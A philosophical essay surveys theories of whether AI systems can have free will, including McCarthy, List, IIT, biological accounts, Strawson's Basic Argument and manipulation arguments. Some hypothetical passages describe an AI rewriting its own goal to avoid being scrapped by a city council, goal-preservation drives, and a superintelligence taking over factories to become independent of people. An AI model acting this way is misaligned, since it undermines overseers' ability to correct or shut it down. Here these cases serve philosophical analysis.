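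People who think that machines can be free disagree about the chess program. McCarthy (2000) thought that it had a little free will and that a car had none, because only the program considers alternatives.

### What a program can do, and what it knows it can do

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that useful robots would need free will and that programmers would have to design it into them. He distinguished the external aspect of free will, which is the set of results an agent can achieve, from the introspective aspect, which is what the agent knows about that set.

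McCarthy defined the external aspect by picturing the world as a system of connected machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, we imagine cutting its output wires and feeding our own signals into the rest of the system. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would do so, regardless of what its own program will actually make it send.

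His example has three machines that all start at 0. The second is a counter that adds up what the other two send it and never goes down. The first machine's program makes it send a 2 at the first step, so the counter jumps from 0 to 2 and is never at 1. If the first machine had sent a 1 instead, the counter would have gone to 1, so the first machine *can* put the counter at 1 but won't. The third machine cannot, because whatever it sends, the counter still receives the 2 from the first. All three machines are completely deterministic, yet the first and third clearly differ in what they can do.

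McCarthy thought a robot should use roughly this notion of "can" when it decides what to do. Until it finishes reasoning, it has not computed what it will do, so it makes sense for it to consider everything its outputs could achieve.

On this definition, though, what an agent can do depends on its place in the world and not on how it works inside, which gives odd results for people. If we draw the boundary between agent and world at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, since some movement of his joints would take him over it. If we draw it where nerve signals reach his muscles, he can't jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle even if he never learned. McCarthy therefore imagined drawing it at an "organ of will", which sends decisions to the rest of the brain. Then the man can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy concluded that no single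 notion of "can" is best, and that each is useful for some purpose.

None of these cuts captures the case of Luke, whose agoraphobia prevents him from even choosing to go outside. His problem lies in his will itself, and McCarthy's method ignores whatever lies behind the cut. List's 2012 paper rejects conditional accounts of ability for the same reason. McCarthy was not trying to solve that problem, and he set aside praise and blame. He noted that East Germany denied its citizens choices, rather than any freedom that quantum mechanics might provide.

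McCarthy's account of the introspective aspect has no counterpart in List's three conditions. His paper's epigraph is "I can, but I won't", which he credited to a four-year-old, Sarah McCarthy. He showed that a program can represent the same thought with a few lines of logic. It needs to infer that an action is possible, that another possible action has a better result, and that it will therefore not perform the first. The chess programs he had in mind only scored each move in turn and did not consider the list of moves as a whole. A human player notices when she has few good moves and tries to leave her opponent with few. A robot that could do the same might decide that it had too few options and act now to have more later.

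McCarthy thought that this kind of free will comes in degrees and that a machine as intelligent as a person would need nearly as much of it as people have. If he was right, a more intelligent mind could be freer in one respect, because it could know more about its own options and do more to increase them.

### Machines that appear to choose

In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will*, Maier (2023) takes his definition of free will from decision theory. An agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them, meaning that its choice takes effect. The definition doesn't mention consciousness or blame, and Maier thinks that dolphins, pigs and dogs satisfy it. A dolphin that can take several routes to the same place chooses which one to take, whereas outside forces determine which of several possible paths a rock takes as it rolls down a hill.

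Maier sets a stricter standard than Dennett's. He asks whether decision theory describes an AI system correctly, not just usefully. A marionette, for example, might be easier to describe if we pretended that it made choices, but the description would be false.

Maier's argument for machine freedom is inductive. AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess and Go, appears to consider its moves and pick one, and we should accept that appearance unless we have a reason not to. Maier considers several possible reasons. One is that AI systems are made of silicon, but he sees no reason why freedom should depend on the material. Another is that they have no bodies, but choosing between answers hardly requires a body, and engineers can supply one anyway. A third is that people programmed them. Maier agrees that a calculator's program leaves it no choice about 4 + 4. But AlphaZero's abilities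 come largely from training, and if it still counts as "programmed" in some broader sense, our own brains may well be too.

The last reply is persuasive but incomplete. Maier also points out that AlphaZero, unlike a calculator, may respond differently to the same opening move. This is weaker support, because the variation may come from a random draw, and adding a random number to a calculator's answers would not make it any freer. The larger gap in his argument is between usefully describing something as an agent and correctly describing it as one. Maier says we can usefully describe marionettes and drones as agents, although they are not. But a good drone would appear to make choices just as AlphaZero does, so he needs to say what else would show that the description is true of AlphaZero and only useful for the drone.

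Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, reaches the opposite verdict about drones. He applies List's three conditions to language models combined with memory, planning and the means to carry out plans. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present unmanned aircraft. He found that both met all three conditions, and said we have to assume the latest AI agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

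Martela imagined the drones, so they can only illustrate the conditions. Voyager is better evidence because it exists. Martela says we *have* to explain it as an agent that makes choices, but it may only be convenient to do so. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but is more cautious here. He says he wants to provide criteria, not to establish that any current system meets them.

Martela and List also differ about how to describe the free will they attribute to these agents. Martela claims only that the agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from "physical free will". List rejects the distinction because it suggests that the functional kind is second best. He thinks that free will exists only at the level of agency, in people and machines alike, so machines don't lack a physical kind that people have.

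### Responding to reasons

Some compatibilists think it is a mistake to look for alternative possibilities. In 1998, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based their account of responsibility on *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. For the purchasing program, the test is whether it would have refused the offer if the bearings had been faulty or the warehouse full, not whether it could have refused in exactly the same state. A deterministic program can pass this test because different inputs can lead it to different decisions.

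This avoids the trouble with random seeds, because the test concerns how the system's choices change when the reasons change, not whether they could differ when the reasons stay the same. It also explains why a thermostat is a poor candidate for free will. A thermostat responds only to temperature, so it would respond to a house fire as it does to any other source of heat.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, looked for reasons-responsiveness in language models. She gave them moral dilemmas and then changed the circumstances, for example by adding a personal relationship or social pressure, or asked them to reconsider their answers. She turned off random sampling so that the same text would always produce the same answer. The models adjusted their judgements when they received new information or when an inconsistency became apparent, and she concluded that they had some degree of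 compatibilist free will.

The experiment shows that a deterministic system can vary its answers with the considerations it is given. But Porter said in advance that her hypothesis would fail if the answers stayed the same, and that test is too easy to pass. Social pressure is often a bad reason to change one's mind, yet a model that changed its answers whenever someone pressured it would count as a success. A better test would make both relevant and irrelevant changes and check that only the relevant ones affected the answers. Porter also says that models experience psychological discomfort when they notice inconsistencies, but their answers alone cannot show this.

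### Goals, consciousness and blame

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two researchers at Sharif University of Technology accept List's three conditions as necessary for free will but not sufficient. They distinguish three levels. At the first, *functional autonomy*, a system pursues fixed goals flexibly without anyone controlling it from moment to moment. They think List's conditions amount only to this, and they place every current AI system at this level. At the second, *strong free will*, a system can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values. At the third, *moral responsibility*, it is sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons, so that praise and blame make sense.

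The Sharif researchers argue that a system can't reach the second level unless it is conscious and has certain emotions, such as guilt, pride and regret. They call these emotions "Strawsonian" after P. F. Strawson, who argued in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* that holding people responsible is closely connected with *reactive attitudes* such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. If a stranger shoves you, you resent it, but much less once you learn that he tripped. We tend to drop such attitudes towards someone who is severely deranged, and think instead about how to treat or manage him. Strawson doubted that believing in determinism could or should make us take that detached view of everyone.

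The Sharif researchers cite experiments in which people credited robots with free will only if they assumed the robots were conscious, and in which emotions such as guilt explained the connection. This is evidence about how people use the idea of free will, but it does not establish that they are right to use it that way. People might find it hard to imagine a robot that made real choices and felt nothing.

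List thinks such a robot is possible. He defines free will by facts that an outside observer could in principle establish, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like for the subject. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just as we do but has no experiences, would have free will by his definition. A being that had experiences but controlled nothing would be conscious without having free will. List accepts that free will and consciousness may usually occur together in humans and other complex animals.

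He separates responsibility from free will in a similar way. Great apes probably meet his three conditions, but they are not morally responsible because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. So he agrees with the Sharif researchers that a machine could choose and control its actions without deserving blame for them. His third condition requires intentions to make a difference to actions, and in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* he defends free will as a real phenomenon that emerges at a higher level. The researchers are therefore wrong to say that he treats descriptions at the level of agency as summaries with no causal force.

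Their main disagreement is about the second level. The demand for revisable goals has some appeal, because a being that could never question its deepest aim seems to lack something that people have. But greater intelligence might make this demand harder to meet. If Bostrom is right that an intelligent agent has reason to protect its final goal from change, a superintelligence with a single final goal could be very good at other tasks but poor at reconsidering that goal.

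It is less clear that revising a goal requires feelings. The Sharif researchers say that nothing can matter to a system without experiences. But a system with several ultimate goals might find that pursuing one kept it from achieving the others, and give that one up for that reason. Whether it would care about the goals it kept is a separate question, and it would take an argument to show that a system must care about its goals to count as having revised them.

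The Sharif researchers also have a practical worry that developers will escape blame by saying the system made the decision. Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, although he adds that free will alone isn't enough for this. Developers have no such excuse on List's view, just as we still hold a dog's owner responsible for letting it off the lead even if the dog chose to bite.

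However, separating free will from responsibility leaves out much of the traditional dispute. Wright points out that this dispute was largely about whether people have the control that would justify blaming them. Economists and psychologists need the idea of choice to explain what people do, but they aren't trying to explain when blame is fair, so the success of their theories can't settle the dispute. If List is right, a machine could be free in the sense in which these sciences assume people are free. But someone could accept that and still doubt that people deserve blame for anything.

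## The view that no machine can be free, however intelligent

List and Martela think that a machine can be free if it has the right organisation. Others think that people have something that a computer lacks and a better program could not supply. Libertarians think it is the ability to make choices that nothing fixes in advance, while some scientists think it is consciousness or being alive.

### Undetermined choices

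The philosopher Robert Kane, a libertarian, places free will in moments of conflict, when an agent has strong reasons for each of two actions and must make an effort to decide. In his best-known example, a woman hurrying to an important meeting sees a man attacking someone in an alley, and she wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane describes her as trying to make both choices at once, while undetermined events in her brain mean that neither effort is certain to succeed. Whichever choice she makes, she does something she was trying to do, for a reason of her own, so Kane denies that it is just luck. He calls such choices self-forming actions because they shape her character, and he thinks she can be responsible for later acts that her character determines.

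A quantum random source would give a machine the indeterminism that Kane requires, but not the other things he requires. In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, Sanchis (2018) adds only chance to an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. Its usual rule is to drive in the rain, cycle under a grey sky and walk in fine weather. After choosing by this rule, it can immediately question the choice, under influences it may know nothing about, and pick at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying put. Sanchis says that this ability gives the agent free will. But if the agent draws driving on a sunny day, it drives for no reason, and the random step has taken away some of its control.

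An engineer could come closer to meeting Kane's requirements for free will. Suppose the factory's purchasing program has two aims, to keep the warehouse full and to stay loyal to an old supplier, and a rival's cheap bearings bring them into conflict. A separate process builds up the case for each option, quantum noise disturbs both processes, and the program takes the option whose process reaches a threshold first. The past does not determine the outcome, and either way the program acts on an aim it already had. Present language models would still fall short in one respect, because their weights stay constant after training, so a hard choice does not change the network that makes the next one. A machine that kept learning from its own choices would not have this limitation.

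Kane might reply that the program is not really making an effort, because effort is something one feels. In that case the machine lacks consciousness, and a quantum source is irrelevant. If effort doesn't have to be felt, the program is in the same position as the woman and faces the same difficulty from chance, since nothing would explain why one of two identical copies bought the bearings and the other refused. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) object similarly in *Only what exists can cause* that the options before Kane's agent may still be a product of the past with some chance added.

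### Agents as causes

Some libertarians, such as Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor, say that the agent herself causes a free act. They think of her as a lasting thing with a power to start new chains of events, and they hold that neither her reasons nor chance makes her use this power.

We cannot tell from this theory alone which things have the power. *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems* reports that, according to O'Connor, a system with free will should be sensitive to reasons and able to examine its desires, and perhaps its goals, and to choose based on reasons. A machine might do all of this and still not be a cause in the special sense.

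The best reason to deny that a computer could start a new chain of events is that its circuits already account for everything it does. If the computer as a whole did start one, some transistor would have to do something we would not expect from its inputs and the laws of electronics, which engineers would call a fault. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, accept the equivalent consequence for people. If physics is deterministic, they say, a free choice has to override it, and if physics is probabilistic, free choices have to shift the frequencies of events away from the predicted ones. They therefore attribute free will to a nonphysical part of the agent. *The concept of free will as an infinite metatheoretic recursion* (2015) similarly places quantum AI only slightly above an ordinary robot, because physical causes still govern it.

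However, nobody has found neurons that break the laws of physics either. If the agent's special power leaves no trace in the brain, we cannot tell that people have it and computers do not. If it does leave a trace, defenders of the power need to find that trace in people before they can use its absence in machines as evidence that machines lack the power.

### What no program can prove

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas gave an argument that would apply to every possible computer. It starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

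1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic by fixed rules is equivalent to a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them.
2. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The system cannot prove G without contradicting itself, so G is true.
3. We can see that G is true, though the machine cannot prove it. The same applies to any other machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

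The standard reply is that the third step is too strong. We can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. The machine cannot prove that it is consistent, so to do better we would have to know that it is, and nobody could easily know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. If Lucas's own mind worked like such a system, he could not establish its G. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that everyone else has a superior kind of mind.

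Lucas's argument is also about proof, and Nayakar and Srikanth take the further step needed to reach a conclusion about choice. Suppose one program could predict whether any agent would choose 0 or 1. We could then write a second program that takes an agent's description, uses the first program to predict what that agent would choose if given its own description, and chooses the opposite. If we gave the second program its own description, it would choose 0 if the prediction was 1, and 1 if the prediction was 0. So no program can correctly predict every agent's choices. Nayakar and Srikanth conclude that free will involves something no computer can calculate, and that AI therefore cannot simulate it.

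But the agent that defeats the predictor in this proof is itself a program. The proof is a version of Turing's result that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Machines therefore have the kind of unpredictability it establishes, so that unpredictability cannot be what distinguishes people from machines.

Nayakar and Srikanth also describe free will by a number, α, which is the probability that an agent follows her own understanding when it conflicts with her natural compulsions. A saint, with an α of 1, always does good, while a "conscientious criminal" with an α of 0.5 does good half the time. They think α is in general uncomputable but that researchers could estimate it by experiment. An engineer could then use a weighted coin to give a machine nearly the same α. Nayakar and Srikanth accept that no experiment could reveal free will directly, so they cannot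 point to anything the machine would fail to do.

### Integrated information

Tononi and colleagues agree with libertarians that people have alternatives and are the real causes of their actions, but they derive this from *integrated information theory* (IIT), a theory of consciousness, rather than from chance.

IIT begins with features that its supporters think every experience must have, such as existing for its own subject and being a single whole. Tononi and colleagues then ask what a physical system would need to match them. They define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them, and they look at the power a system has over its own states. They measure how far the system is a whole by imagining it divided at its weakest point and calculating how much of this power the division would destroy. This amount is called φ (phi). If the division would destroy none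 of it, φ is zero and the system is only a collection of parts.

Many overlapping sets of parts may have some φ. According to IIT, only the set with the most φ exists in its own right, and that set is a conscious being. In people, Tononi and colleagues expect it to be a network mainly towards the back of the cortex, whose individual neurons do not exist in their own right. Tononi and colleagues also hold that only what exists in its own right can really cause anything. So when a woman decides to raise her hand, she, rather than her neurons, is the cause. To be free, she must also be aware of alternatives, weigh reasons, decide and control what she does, whether or not the future is physically open.

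To show why a computer fails, Tononi and colleagues compare a circuit of four logic gates with a computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two behave identically, but the small circuit is a whole with a φ above zero, while the computer's φ is zero. Some of the computer's components, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little φ of their own, but it would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Tononi and colleagues say that neither the size of the computer nor the complexity of what it simulates makes any difference. On their view, even a perfect simulation of a human brain would not be anyone, and a superintelligence on ordinary chips could not cause anything or be responsible for it.

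It sounds absurd that a machine could redesign a country's industry without causing anything. Tononi and colleagues allow that such a machine would be a cause in a looser sense, as a rock is when it rolls into an empty car. But this looser sense covers everything an observer could see the machine do. The small circuit and its simulation respond to every input in the same way, so a compatibilist will say they have the same control over what they do. If IIT is right, the difference is that the simulation isn't conscious. The argument therefore depends on the premise that free will requires consciousness, which Tononi and colleagues take to be generally accepted but List rejects.

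The argument also depends on integrated information theory (IIT) being true. One piece of evidence for IIT is that people can lose the cerebellum without a direct effect on their consciousness, although it has many more neurons than the cortex. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum is divided into separate modules. But this evidence concerns which parts of the brain support experience, and someone could accept it and still think that neurons exist and cause things. Tononi and colleagues propose further tests that would compare reflexes with deliberate decisions, such as choosing a charity, to see whether only voluntary movements originate in the conscious network. A positive result would also be compatible with neurons existing and causing things.

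In 2014, Aaronson objected to IIT more directly, arguing that a large array of simple logic gates, wired in the right way, could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a device could be conscious. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt the theory, on which the case against computers depends.

### The argument from life

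Some biologists think that an agent has to make itself. Farnsworth (2017) argues in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* that we cannot attribute free will to something unless we can say where it ends and the rest of the world begins. He draws the boundary by asking what controls what. A living cell consists of parts that it has made, and each part depends on the whole cell to exist. Farnsworth calls such a system a *Kantian whole*, after a definition by the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

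A simple chemical example is a pair of molecules, A and B, in which A speeds up the reaction that makes B, and B speeds up the reaction that makes A. The pair needs raw materials from outside, but it produces everything else it consists of. A Mars rover does not make itself in this way. People gathered its materials, assembled them and wrote its program, including its goal. Farnsworth concludes that the rover is an extension of ourselves, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover together with its human design team seems to meet his condition, but the rover alone does not.

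Farnsworth's other conditions are easier for a machine to meet. The agent has to model itself and its surroundings, work out what would follow from each possible response, and choose one according to a goal of its own. For "deep" free will, it also needs some choice about its goals, which requires at least two levels of goal and choice. Farnsworth thinks an ordinary computer could in principle do the computing. He doesn't think consciousness is necessary, and he suggests that fairly simple animals may have free will if they can learn.

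Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist and neuroscientist, also traces free will back to the origin of life in his book *Free Agents* (2023). In *Life, agency, and the evolution of free will*, he says that living things keep up a barrier against the outside world and do work to stay organised. Big Biology's *Nothing in biology makes sense except through time* (2023) summarises his main thesis as the claim that all organisms have agency, and that free will is our name for the human version of it. Nervous systems later allowed animals to imagine several actions and choose between them. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, Mitchell thinks indeterminacy allowed free will to arise, but that free will does not depend on it after that.

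These biological accounts explain why a machine's goals might not be its own. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a thermostat's purpose comes from its designer or user, whereas an organism's processes help to maintain that organism. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) adds that a conventional robot may behave as if it cared about its situation, but has nothing at stake. *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* applies a similar view to superintelligence. It argues that intelligence can be wholly artificial, as it is in books and databases, but that only living agents use chance to produce new goal-directed behaviour, and only they can be responsible.

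By Bostrom's argument about survival, the machine that runs a city's water supply would protect itself because this helps keep the pressure steady. According to Farnsworth, the order is reversed in an organism, because its highest goal is part of being that organism.

The best reply is that the history of an agent's goals does not determine whether it controls its actions now. Farnsworth says that an agent's highest goal, including a human's, always comes from natural selection, design or something arbitrary, and never from its own free choice. So it is hard to see why getting a goal from a designer should disqualify a machine when getting one from natural selection does not disqualify a person. He would answer that a person also makes her own body. But a patient who relies on machines for breathing, feeding and dialysis maintains much less of her body than a healthy person does, and she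 may be just as free when she decides whether to continue treatment. People can also choose to die for a cause, so the ends they choose need not serve the survival of the body.

Evolution may still explain how free will first arose. Closer To Truth's *Mitchell's Free Agents*, a summary that Mitchell checked in December 2025, describes free will as real and fully physical. If that is right, no obvious principle would prevent people from building a system with the same organisation, although it might have to be more like an artificial organism than a program.

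### Meaning and commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the engineer Keshet (2026) makes a narrower, five-step argument against free will in systems based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

1. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to make commitments.
2. To make commitments, it needs *intrinsic intentionality*, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
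3. Agency of this kind is a form of free will, the one that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Therefore they are not morally responsible.

Intentionality here means being about something. If a woman sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog, and it means this to her. A thermometer that reads 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people interpret it. If there is no dog, the woman is mistaken in a way that a broken thermometer with a wrong reading is not. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived.

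Keshet gives several reasons for grouping language models with the thermometer. Developers train them to predict the next token of existing text, which rewards learning how words go together, not whether sentences are true. A model that learns only from text can relate words only to other words. Some models also process images and sound, but he cites studies in which they relied mostly on text. Picking a token at random adds no authorship. He extends the point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several answers. Picking the answer that comes up most often is not the same as recognising a reason for it.

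Keshet is right about random sampling, but his claims about training don't establish his fourth step. A training objective is a standard for success, and we can't infer from it what a system had to develop to meet it. Natural selection favors reproductive success regardless of meaning or truth, yet it produced creatures whose thoughts mean something to them. Predicting text might likewise require a model to represent what the text is about, as List suggests. This doesn't prove that language models have intrinsic intentionality, but we can't rule it out by describing the objective.

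Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that developers use sampling only after training, but they now commonly use it during training too, in a stage of reinforcement learning where the model generates answers and they reward those that succeed, such as code that works. The model then learns from the results of what it produces as well as from human text. Keshet could reply that success still means nothing to the model, because the rewards come from outside. That objection would rest on a claim about what it takes for something to matter to a system, rather than on the fact that the model learns from text.

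Keshet considers four objections in an appendix. The first appeals to Dennett's intentional stance. Keshet replies that successfully treating something as if it had beliefs does not show that the beliefs mean anything to it. List makes a similar criticism of Dennett, and it seems correct. The second objection comes from *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief or desire because of the role it plays within the system. Keshet replies that two systems with the same inputs and outputs might differ in whether their states mean anything to them. This doesn't answer functionalists, because their view is about how a system works inside, not only its inputs and outputs.

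He replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations govern language models, so the models do not respond to reasons. But being governed by correlations does not rule out responding to reasons. Electrical and chemical events govern a brain, and a person can respond to reasons because of how those events are organised. Experiments like Porter's, but with a stricter test, are needed to find out whether the statistics in a network are organised in a similar way.

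The last objection is that language models produce good moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may generate an argument for keeping promises in one conversation and an argument for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. This is his most persuasive point, because someone who makes a commitment has to keep it or admit breaking it. But people are inconsistent too, and an agent with a lasting memory could record its promises, notice a conflict and change its plans. Keshet would call that a simulation of commitment. Unless he says what else a machine would have to do, his conclusion will not depend on anything machines actually lack.

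Even if all five of Keshet's steps were sound, a machine could have another kind of free will. The third step concerns the free will that responsibility requires, and List separates free will from responsibility.

### Present designs and all possible machines

Of these arguments, only Lucas's and the related one by Nayakar and Srikanth are meant to show that computers can't have free will because they compute, and both fail for reasons that don't depend on how capable computers become. The theory that agents are causes would rule out free will for any machine whose parts fully account for its behaviour, and for people too if the parts of their brains fully account for theirs.

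The others leave room for machines of a different design. Keshet limits his case to systems that learn by predicting tokens and produce output by sampling. Farnsworth says that the main obstacle for *present-day* robots is that they are not Kantian wholes. He notes that John von Neumann's self-copying programs cannot yet build themselves from physical materials and need a human programmer to make the first copy. Tononi and colleagues discuss only digital computers "as currently built", leaving aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose circuits imitate the structure of a brain.

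A machine could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A robot that mined its own metals and made its own chips might meet Farnsworth's requirement, but if the chips were conventional, it would still be a collection of parts according to IIT. A brain-like computer might satisfy IIT but fail Farnsworth's test because people built and maintained it. If IIT is correct, moving a program from an ordinary chip to a brain-like one could make an unfree system free without changing any of its decisions.

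Greater intelligence alone would not meet any of these requirements, so a superintelligence could lack free will on all of these views. But a superintelligence skilled at engineering might be able to build itself a new kind of processor, or take over the factories that produce its parts. Farnsworth's account therefore has the uncomfortable consequence that the machine would come closer to being free by making itself independent of people.

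## The view that neither people nor machines are free

On Farnsworth's account, a free agent has to make its own body. Other philosophers think a free agent would have to make its own character, and that nothing can do this. If they are right, machines lack free will for the same reason people do, and greater intelligence would not change that.

### The Basic Argument

The best-known argument for this conclusion is Galen Strawson's Basic Argument, from *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). Strawson is the son of P. F. Strawson, who wrote *Freedom and Resentment*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

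1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking.
2. So you are truly responsible for your acts only if you are also truly responsible for being that way, at least in some important mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for the way you are, you must have deliberately brought it about that you are that way.
4. You could do this only in the light of preferences, values or ideals that you already had.
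5. You would have to be truly responsible for those as well, so you must have chosen them in the light of still earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The argument does not depend on determinism. Chance may have shaped parts of your character, but Strawson thinks it absurd that random factors could help make you responsible for how you are. He makes the same objection to Kane. If an agent's effort to do her duty succeeds partly because of undetermined events, he asks, why is she not merely lucky? He also considers a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides between her desires. This self would decide as it does because of the way it *is*, and it did not make itself either. The same problem would arise if an engineer gave the factory's purchasing program a supervising module that could overrule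 its goals.

If people have true responsibility in Strawson's sense, then it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment for what some of them have done. Nobody has to believe in hell to understand the idea. Strawson thinks most people believe they are responsible in this way because of how choices feel. For example, if you are about to spend your last ten-pound note on a cake and someone is collecting for charity on the steps of the shop, it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you, even if you believe in determinism.

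Compatibilists reject the second step. They say you are responsible for an act if no compulsion, threat or similar constraint made you do it, however you became the sort of person who would do it. Strawson agrees that people can have this kind of responsibility, but he denies that it could make any punishment ultimately just. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that the demand to be the ultimate source of one's acts only expresses the intuition that determinism rules out freedom, so it cannot support that intuition. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. For example, people tend to excuse a violent man when they learn that his parents beat him, but they admire a naturally kind woman without asking how she became kind.

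None of these replies shows that anyone has the extreme responsibility Strawson describes. They only challenge his assumption that fair blame requires it.

### A machine that rewrites its own goals

People have limited power over their characters, so it might seem that a mind with complete power over its own could escape the argument.

Suppose the machine that runs a city's water supply can rewrite its own goals. Its engineers gave it goal A, steady pressure at any cost. The city council dislikes the bills and may scrap the machine. The machine estimates a 60 per cent chance of steady pressure over the next century if it keeps goal A. If it adopts goal B, steady pressure at moderate cost, the council will probably leave it in service, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. So it replaces A with B. From then on it values low cost for its own sake and turns down some repairs that goal A would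 have required.

The machine chose B by A's standard, since it compared the two futures only by the chance of steady pressure. It did not choose A. If it later uses B to choose a goal C, we can trace C back through B and A to the engineers.

Now suppose the two futures had come out equal, at 75 per cent each, and the machine drew a random number to break the tie. Then nothing about the machine explains why it ended up with B. It could also combine the two methods, with A setting the odds at 70 to 30 and a random draw deciding the outcome. But the machine is responsible for neither A nor the draw, and it is hard to see how combining them would make it responsible for B.

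Strawson makes the same point about people, using the name "S-procedures" for deliberate efforts to reshape one's own character. We make the efforts we do because of how we already are, which may itself result partly from earlier efforts. If we go back far enough, we reach a first effort, which came from heredity, environment or chance. A machine that rewrote itself a million times in an hour would still have made the first change with a goal it had not chosen. If it later used B to choose A again, it would have chosen A, but only because A had led it to B.

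Perhaps the machine adopts B for a better reason. It might work out that its wastefulness leaves farms downstream without water, and conclude that B is the better goal. It would then be changing its goal because of a fact about B, not just because of a preference the engineers installed. Many compatibilists would say that a mind that can change its goals for reasons like this has all the freedom anyone could want. Strawson would reply that the machine must already have been the kind of thing that responds to such facts, and that it did not choose to be that way.

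A machine that could rewrite its own goals could still have more self-determination than people have, if self-determination comes in degrees. Strawson grants that people can change themselves in some respects. But they do it slowly and indirectly, and an addict who hates his craving cannot simply delete it. A machine might inspect its motives, try out a change on a copy of itself and reverse the change if the results were bad. Its own informed choices could then shape much more of its character.

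It might not gain so much, for two reasons. First, if Bostrom is right about goal preservation, a machine will rarely want to change its final goal. Second, a machine that does replace its final goal may be designing a successor more than forming its own character. A woman who becomes more patient over ten years can judge each step partly by the values she is acquiring, but the water machine judged the whole change by A and then discarded A. The earlier version designed the later one, so we need to ask whether an agent can be free if something else designed it.

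### Plum, Ernie and their designers

Manipulation arguments describe a designed agent who meets every condition that compatibilists have proposed and yet seems unfree. The most influential is the philosopher Derk Pereboom's, which has four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts on a desire that he endorses and could resist. He would have acted differently if he had had certain other reasons, and he sometimes acts for moral reasons.

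1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning more selfish just before he thinks about White. They know that he will then decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists cannot control Plum directly, but they created him and programmed him to reason in an often selfish way, with the same result.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
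4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case. He finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either.

Critics objected that the neuroscientists in the first case, who in an earlier version controlled Plum from moment to moment, bypass his agency altogether. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, answers that brief outside influences are common and do not usually bypass a person's agency. A bad smell can make people judge others more harshly, but the judgement is still theirs. He also imagines that the scientists measure selfishness in units and add exactly 15, the smallest amount that will work. If Plum had just received an unexpectedly large pay rise, they would have needed 16, and with only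 15 he would have spared White. So Plum still responds to his circumstances, but the scientists have correctly calculated that 15 units will make him kill on this day.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, the designer acts much earlier. Kearns (2011) quotes the story in *Aborting the zygote argument*. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the present state of the universe to work out how to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She puts the zygote in a woman's womb. Thirty years later, Ernie is sane, well informed and self-controlled. He thinks the matter over, judges it best to perform the act that brings the event about, and does so.

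1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible.
2. As far as freedom is concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie's origin and that of any normal person in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first step. He suggests that an incompatibilist might defend that step by comparing Diana to the designers of a robot, who program its response to each stimulus.

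Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is both determinism and having a designer, then ordinary people differ from Ernie, because nobody designed them. If determinism alone is enough, then Diana is irrelevant, and only someone who already believes that determinism rules out freedom will accept the first step on that ground. Pereboom's account of what such stories are for suggests an answer. He uses the manipulators to make visible a kind of causation that we normally overlook, much as a plumber adds dye to water to find a leak that is already there. But the comparison works only if people react to the causation and not to the manipulators, which is hard to be sure of.

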